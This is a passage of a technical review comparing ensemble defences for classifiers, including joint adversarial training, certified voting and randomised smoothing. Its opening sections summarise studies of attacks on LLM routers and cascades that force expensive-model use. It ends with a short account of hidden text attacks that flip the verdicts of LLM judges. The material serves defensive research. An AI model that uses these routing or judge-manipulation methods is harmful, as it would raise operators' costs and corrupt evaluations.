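In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attacked four open-source routers by adding the same short text to every query. Depending on the router and the type of question, the share of queries sent to the expensive model rose from 43–81% to 88–100%. Answers to school mathematics problems improved because the expensive model was better at solving them. A user might therefore use the attack to get the expensive model's answers at the price of a service that mostly uses the cheap one. The paper measured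 routing decisions, not bills, and in most of the tests a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, stood in for the expensive one.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four routers with GPT-4o as the expensive model. (This is not the team that attacked gated ensembles.) The success rates below are for school mathematics problems that the routers would otherwise have sent to the cheap model.

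| Attacker's knowledge | Success rate across routers |
|---|---|
| The router's scores | 85.8–99.2% |
| No access to the router | 41.0–90.4% |
| Full knowledge (one router only) | 69.2% |

When the four routers decided by majority vote, 99–100% of the queries still reached the expensive model across the three kinds of attack. The same text fooled most of the routers at once, so this small ensemble gave no protection against a shared vulnerability.

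Their defence, RerouteGuard, is a classifier that screens queries before they reach the router. It compares each new query with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. In the main tests it detected over 99% of attacks and cut their success rate to zero. However, the test attacks used the same three methods as the training attacks, with different added texts. When an attacker with full knowledge also optimised against RerouteGuard, 26–32% of attempts succeeded, compared with 86–99% without the defence. A stronger adaptive attack might do better.

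False alarms also matter, because most queries are legitimate. Zhang and colleagues give the average false-positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. At 2.5%, if 1% of queries are hostile, RerouteGuard would block about 25 legitimate queries for every 10 attacks. It wrongly flagged complex legitimate queries more often, about 4% of the time, and these are the queries that most need the expensive model.

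Cascades of language models are vulnerable too. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked cascades in which a cheap model answers first and a separate module decides whether to consult a stronger one. Across 33 configurations, the attacks raised token cost by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. An attack on a cascade can cost the operator more than one on a router, because the operator also pays for the cheap model's answer.

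### What this implies for defensive ensembles

None of these experiments tried to increase the computation needed to run an ensemble built to resist adversarial examples. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes SQUAD, a method that stops once enough members agree and reduces delay by up to 70.6%, but notes that its resistance to slowdown attacks is not established. The stopping rule in Efficient Ensemble Defense has not been shown to resist them either. Jung and Song's speed measurements suggest that an attack that disabled this rule would add 3% to 29% to the running time.

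Separate members could be harder to slow down than the exits of one network. To force the full computation under a confidence rule, the attacker has to keep the confidence of every member but the last below the threshold. This should be easier with exits, because they share their early layers. DeepSloth also transferred poorly between separately trained networks, but a joint attack on the members might succeed where transfer fails.

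For rules based on agreement, diversity could make the ensemble easier to slow down. Suppose a system stops if its first two members agree and otherwise runs all five. If an attacker fools the first member but not the second, the system runs all five, though its final answer may still be right. With the DVERGE members that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested, about 87% of attacks on the first member would trigger the full computation. Training that reduces transfer between members therefore helps protect the answer but makes it easier for an attacker to force the system to run every member.

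Attacks designed to cause errors can also increase the computation an ensemble uses. Mangal and colleagues' attack on certified cascades prevents the early members from issuing certificates, so the system runs later members too, although they measured only the errors. Attacks that cause errors by shifting a gate's weights need not increase computation if the gate always runs the same number of members.

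### Caps, rate limits and fixed costs

A cap limits how many members an input can use. With five members, a cap of three cuts worst-case compute by 40%, but the ensemble loses two members on the inputs that were difficult for the first three, including adversarial examples. The cap also has to apply before the step that uses the most compute. Gu and colleagues give the example of object detectors that limit how many objects they report, but only after comparing all the candidates. Similarly, an ensemble that ran all five members and counted only three votes would save no compute.

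Rate limits work better if they count member runs rather than requests. Hong and colleagues and Shafran and colleagues both suggest flagging users whose inputs trigger the high-compute path unusually often. Flagging penalises people with difficult but legitimate inputs, and an attacker can avoid it by spreading the traffic over many accounts. If each account may trigger B high-compute runs at once and R more per second, n accounts can trigger n(B + Rt) in t seconds.

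A limit on the total closes this gap, but legitimate users share it with the attacker. The GateDrain study tested such a limit on all users who had not logged in. When the attacker used many accounts, the limit cut the delay for the slowest 1% of ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system also refused 52.1% of these users' legitimate cloud requests, up from 2.8% without the limit. Refused requests received the small model's answer, which lowered overall accuracy on ordinary images from 89.7% to 85.5%.

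That fallback is riskier in a defensive ensemble. An attacker could exhaust the shared budget with slow inputs, then send an adversarial example that only has to fool the first member. The ensemble could avoid this error by refusing to answer, but that would let the attacker shut down the service.

An attacker can't trigger extra computation if the ensemble does the same amount for every input. The operator can run all five members every time, which in the earlier example means 2.8 times the computation on ordinary traffic. Running a fixed smaller number, or one chosen at random, takes less computation but loses whatever the other members add. If every answer takes the same time, attackers also can't use response times to learn which inputs trigger extra computation. An operator who keeps early stopping could hide this by delaying the quick answers, but users would then lose the speed advantage.

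## When an ensemble does add robustness

The best evidence for ensemble defences comes from ensembles whose members are adversarially trained together. A fair test compares such an ensemble with a single model that takes as much computation to train and run, because a single model also becomes more robust with more parameters or more data.

### Two members trained as one model

Grefenstette and colleagues made such a comparison on CIFAR-10 in 2018. Their basic model was a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier with unusually wide layers. They adversarially trained one copy alone, two copies separately, and two or four copies jointly. They also trained one network 1.5 times as wide, with roughly as many parameters as two copies. They trained every model on equal numbers of unaltered images and images altered by a seven-step attack.

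In joint training, the attack targets the average of the members' probabilities, and each update changes all the members to improve that average. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | 500-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, ordinary training | 95% | 38% | 2% |
| One copy, adversarial training | 84% | 45% | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarial training | 85% | 47% | 47% |
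| Two copies, trained separately | – | – | 47% |
| Two copies, trained jointly | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Four copies, trained jointly | 88% | 52% | – |

Two jointly trained members beat the wider network by five points, although the wider network has about 12% more parameters. Two separately trained members only matched it. Going from two members to four brought no further gain under 20-step PGD.

Joint training changes what each member learns. Let pₘ(y) be the probability that member m gives to the correct class y. The loss on the averaged output is −log of the mean of these probabilities, and its gradient with respect to member m's weights is

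−wₘ · ∇ log pₘ(y), where wₘ = pₘ(y) / Σⱼ pⱼ(y)

In separate training, every member learns from every image at full strength (wₘ = 1). In joint training, if one of two members gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, the first receives four times the weight of the second. Members therefore learn most from the images they already handle best, and they specialise. The training images also change, because the attack targets the members' average output rather than one member.

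The four-member ensemble shows clear signs of specialisation. On unaltered images, its members scored between 49% and 79% individually and 87.6% together. Under the strongest attack that Grefenstette and colleagues tried, they scored between 23.7% and 43.9% individually and 49.7% together.

An ensemble can beat its best member in this way if its members are confident when right and disagree with each other when wrong. Suppose one of four members gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the other three are wrong, each giving the correct class 0.2 and some other class 0.6. The correct class averages 0.375. If the three choose different wrong classes, no wrong class can average more than 0.275, even if it receives all the probability left over from the other members, so the ensemble is right although three of its four members are wrong. If all three choose the same wrong class, that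 class averages at least 0.45 and the ensemble is wrong. Grefenstette and colleagues suggested that greater confidence on robust images might explain their result, but did not test the idea.

Their attacks were thorough for 2018. They removed the softmax from the attack's loss and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. They tried attacking a randomly chosen member at each step, attacking the worst loss, and attacking the mean loss, which worked best. They also tried capping each member's loss, which should keep the attack from continuing to optimise against members it has already fooled, but this weakened the attack.

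These tests predate AutoAttack and MORA, the attack that drops members once they are wrong. The four-member ensemble fell from 52% to 49.7% under the stronger attack, but the published comparison does not test the two-member ensemble or the wider network against it. AutoAttack could lower the figures much further, because it reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles described earlier by four to ten points more than 20-step PGD did. MORA might not add much to that, since it barely improved on AutoAttack against adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles that average probabilities. The five-point advantage over a single network is promising, but it is calculated from upper bounds on robust accuracy.

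### Assigning hard images to the members that handle them best

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, make specialisation explicit. Their method, iGAT, starts from an ensemble that another method has already trained:

1. Run PGD against the ensemble's combined output.
2. For each altered image, rank the members by the probability they give to the correct class.
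3. Assign the image to one member at random, with odds that halve at each rank. With eight members, the best one receives it about half the time and the next about a quarter.
4. Train each member further on its own images, with a penalty on the most confident answer from any member when the ensemble is wrong.

On an ADP ensemble, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.6% to 46.3%. Assigning images to members at random instead gave 42.6%, and favouring the members that handled them worst gave 41.3%.

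iGAT raised ADP's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.5% to 40.4%, but DVERGE's only from 39.2% to 39.5%. The "up to 17%" in the abstract is a relative improvement under PGD, equal to 6.6 percentage points. All these ensembles averaged their members' probabilities. When the rule instead took the highest probability any member gave each class, ADP with iGAT scored only 29.8% under AutoAttack, presumably because one member that is confidently wrong can then determine the prediction.

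Deng and Mu also prove that two members can beat one on pairs of similar images from different classes. A smooth network that classifies one image of such a pair correctly tends to give the other the same label. Suppose a member gets each image right with probability q, but never gets both right. Its expected error rate on the pair is 1 − q. If two members each get a different image right and are more confident about that image than about the other, their average gets both right. The error rate of the two-member ensemble is then at most 1 − 3q², which is lower than 1 − q when q is above one third. (Deng and Mu state the threshold as 42.5% for a related probability p, with q = p − p²/2.)

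The proof assumes that the two members succeed independently, which is its most doubtful assumption. It also covers only errors on given images, without an attacker searching for the worst change. It explains how specialisation could help but does not guarantee robust accuracy.

### Small ensembles against one well-trained network

In their supplement, Deng and Mu compare an ensemble of eight improved ADP members, each a ResNet-20, with a single adversarially trained ResNet-18. At face value, the results strongly favour the ensemble, which scored 46.3% under PGD, while the single network scored 38.3%. The ensemble has about 2.2 million parameters, compared with 11 million for the single network, and takes roughly 60% as much computation per answer.

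But that single network was weak for its architecture. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet-18 trained on one-step attacks and tested under AutoAttack, a harder test. This training method failed in about half of the runs without the paper's new safeguard, but all four runs with it succeeded. The iGAT ensemble is ten points behind this baseline, but it is also much smaller, so the comparison does not show that a single network of its size would do better. Jung and Song's ensemble of pruned networks, which also keeps about 2.2 million parameters, scored 48.1% under AutoAttack. When the total number of parameters is small, pruning copies of one strong network may therefore work better than training eight tiny networks.

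Li and colleagues report the best result for a small ensemble in their 2025 paper *Learning from Peers*. Their method trains three ResNet-20 members against attacks on the ensemble's average. When it trains one member, it gives more weight to images on which the other two disagree, since the third member can settle the answer there. If the other two give the correct class probabilities h_b and h_c, the weight is

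exp(μ · |h_b − h_c|)

It multiplies a penalty on any difference between the member's outputs for the altered and unaltered images. In the most robust version μ is 5, so an image on which the other two disagree completely can count 148 times as much as one on which they agree.

This version scored 51.75% under AutoAttack and 85.7% on unaltered images. A version that puts more emphasis on unaltered images scored 46.7% and 89.1%. If the first result is replicated, it would be a strong argument for ensembles, because the three networks have about 0.8 million parameters in total and the ResNet-18 above, which scored lower, has about fourteen times as many. The first version's accuracy was 59.25% under 20-step PGD, 7.5 points higher than under AutoAttack, so its gradients may be less informative than they should be. Li and colleagues' three-member DVERGE ensemble scored 44.3% under AutoAttack,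 compared with 39.2% for Deng and Mu's ensemble of eight. Differences in training between laboratories can evidently matter as much as the number of members.

### What the best single models cost

Much larger single networks do far better than any of these ensembles. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers, 16 times the basic width) on 500 million samples, most of them images from a generative model. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. Training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the paper's conversion rate, that is nearly a month on one Nvidia H100 running at its theoretical top speed, so a real training run would take longer.

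*MeanSparse* is applied after training and removes small variations in a network's internal features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 with *MeanSparse* at 75.28% robust accuracy, the highest of 98 models published between 2018 and 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% for the same architecture under 50-step PGD, so the choice of attack alone accounts for about three points.

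The next table collects the main results. Li and colleagues use a budget of 0.031, and the others use 8/255, which is almost the same.

| System | Parameters, about | Attack | Robust accuracy | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-20, Li and colleagues | 0.8 million | AutoAttack | 51.8% | 85.7% |
| Eight ResNet-20, iGAT with ADP | 2.2 million | AutoAttack | 40.4% | 85.0% |
| One ResNet-18, one-step training | 11 million | AutoAttack | 50.5% | – |
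| Two Wide ResNets, trained jointly in 2018 | 73 million | 500-step PGD | 52% | 87% |
| One WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | AutoAttack | 71.6% | 93.1% |
| One WideResNet-94-16 | over 316 million | AutoAttack | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| The same architecture with MeanSparse | over 316 million | AutoAttack | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The two 2018 members together have nearly as many parameters as the WideResNet-82-8, which is about 20 points more robust under a stronger attack. The comparison is uneven because the newer network had far more training data, and an ensemble trained on the same data might gain as much. But better data and longer training improved robustness by about four times the five points that joint training gained over a single network in 2018.

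Bartoldson and colleagues also compared single networks trained with the same amount of computation. Their WideResNet-82-8 was about one point more robust than the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters that had seen too little data for its size. They estimate that a designer can halve the size of a well-proportioned model and keep its performance by using about 10% more computation in training. This helps an operator who expects heavy use, because a smaller model needs less computation for each answer, whereas an ensemble needs more with every member added.

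Scaling a single model also has limits. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations. Part of the remaining error comes from the test. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that fooled the best network, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Without the images that the attack had made invalid, the network's accuracy was 79.5%.

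Ensembles may help more with accuracy on unaltered images. Of the 98 models Bunzel lists, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came closest to the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier. It was 4.3 points behind, compared with an average of 12 points. In the 2018 experiment, the jointly trained pair was also more accurate on unaltered images than the wider network.

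### When a vote is provably safe

If a strict majority of members have sound certificates for the same answer, no permitted change to the image can alter the result of a majority vote. Those members will all still give that answer on the altered image, and the rest are too few to outvote them. Cascades lack this protection because an altered image can change which member decides.

Mangal and colleagues extend the argument to weighted votes. Let the weights sum to 1. Let C(k) be the total weight of members that certify class k, and U the total weight of members that certify nothing. The ensemble answers with the class that has the most votes, k*, and certifies it if

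C(k*) > U + C(k) for every other class k

In the worst case, an attacker moves every uncertified vote to one rival class k. That rival then has at most U + C(k), while k* keeps at least C(k*), so k* still wins. A strict majority of certified votes always meets the condition, but a smaller share can be enough. With seven equal members, three certified votes for cat are enough if three other members certify three different rival classes and the seventh is uncertified, because no rival can get more than two votes.

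Mangal and colleagues' thought experiment has three equal members that each correctly certify 50 of 100 images. The first certifies images 1–50, the second 26–75, and the third 1–25 and 51–75. Each of the first 75 images has two certified votes, so the ensemble's certified accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for any member.

No other arrangement of three such members could give a majority on more than 75 images, because they provide 150 certified votes in total and each image needs two. If they all cover the same 50 images, the ensemble certifies 50. If 25 images have all three votes and the other 75 have one each, it certifies only 25. With independent coverage, it again certifies 50% on average. To gain from certified voting, an ensemble therefore needs members whose coverage differs but still overlaps in pairs. For larger ensembles with a strict majority rule, certified accuracy can at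 most approach twice the average member's.

Real members did not achieve this balance. When Mangal and colleagues gave the members of one MNIST cascade equal votes, certified accuracy was 0.01%, compared with 95.5% for the best member. Each later member had trained only on the images left over from earlier members, so their coverage hardly overlapped. Learning the weights from training data usually gave one member more than 99% of the weight.

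Mangal and colleagues then trained three members independently on all the data. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an equal vote certified 43.5% of images, a weighted vote 42.4% and the best member 46.4%. The equal vote was more accurate on unaltered images, at 62.8% compared with 60.9%. They attribute the lack of improvement to too much overlap. But complete overlap would leave the vote level with its members, so weaker members probably caused some of the loss. No vote they tested certified more images than its best member.

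### Many noisy copies of one image

Randomised smoothing produces a certified vote from a single network. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Suppose the network gives the winning class on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change of total length less than

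R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A change of length ‖δ‖ can lower the winning share at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is 0.32.

The system cannot compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit for p from the copies it classifies, which takes most of the computation. The table assumes that every copy gets the same answer and that the limit must hold with 99.9% confidence.

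| Noisy copies classified | Lower limit on p | Certified length at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

Going from 100 copies to 100,000 takes a thousand times as much computation and extends the guarantee about 2.5 times as far. More noise also extends it, but makes the images harder to classify. None of these lengths covers the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value, because changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives a total length of 1.74.

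Mangal and colleagues cite two designs that average the logits of several networks and then certify the average by smoothing. With M networks and n noisy copies of the input, each certificate takes M·n predictions.

The extra members might be worth adding because averaging them can increase the certified length. Suppose the correct class's lead over its rival is normally distributed under the noise, with the same mean and spread for every member. Averaging the members then multiplies the certified length by √n_eff, where n_eff is the effective number of members defined in the earlier discussion of correlation. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 1.67, so the length grows by 29%.

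One network on 5,000 noisy copies takes about as much computation to run as five networks on 1,000 copies each. If a single network gives the winning class on 90% of copies, it can typically certify a length of about 0.30 at σ = 0.25, and the five can certify about 0.37. Adding members can raise p itself, while adding copies only improves the estimate of p and can never bring the single network past 0.32. However, the five networks take five times as much training, and one larger network might raise p by as much.

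### Where to spend the next unit of computation

If a single network is small and poorly trained, better training data and longer training will usually improve robustness more than adding a second network. Until the single network is close to the best result for its size, comparing it with an ensemble mostly shows how weak the baseline is.

After that, a second member is worth testing if it can train jointly with the first and the operator has enough compute to run both on every input. The 2018 results suggest stopping at two unless a third shows a measurable gain. An ensemble may also suit hardware that cannot hold one large model but can run several small ones side by side. The comparison should test the ensemble against AutoAttack and MORA, test a single model that takes as much compute to train and run against equally strong attacks, and measure the accuracy of both on unaltered images.

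For certified votes, the designer can count the images on which enough members certify the correct answer, and drop the ensemble if the best member alone does so on more images. With smoothing, extra members make most sense when the system already classifies so many noisy copies that more copies would barely improve the estimate. The members must also be only partly correlated under noise.

An operator who already has several models and doesn't know which is weakest can also combine them to avoid relying on a bad one. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied language models that grade other models' answers. Attacks hidden in the text changed the verdict of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, 73.8% of the time, but changed the majority verdict of seven different models only 19.3% of the time. Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable open model in the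 study, so the vote protects against having chosen a bad judge. Whether that protection justifies making seven times as many predictions depends on how often the same attacks, adapted to each target, would fool the best single judge.
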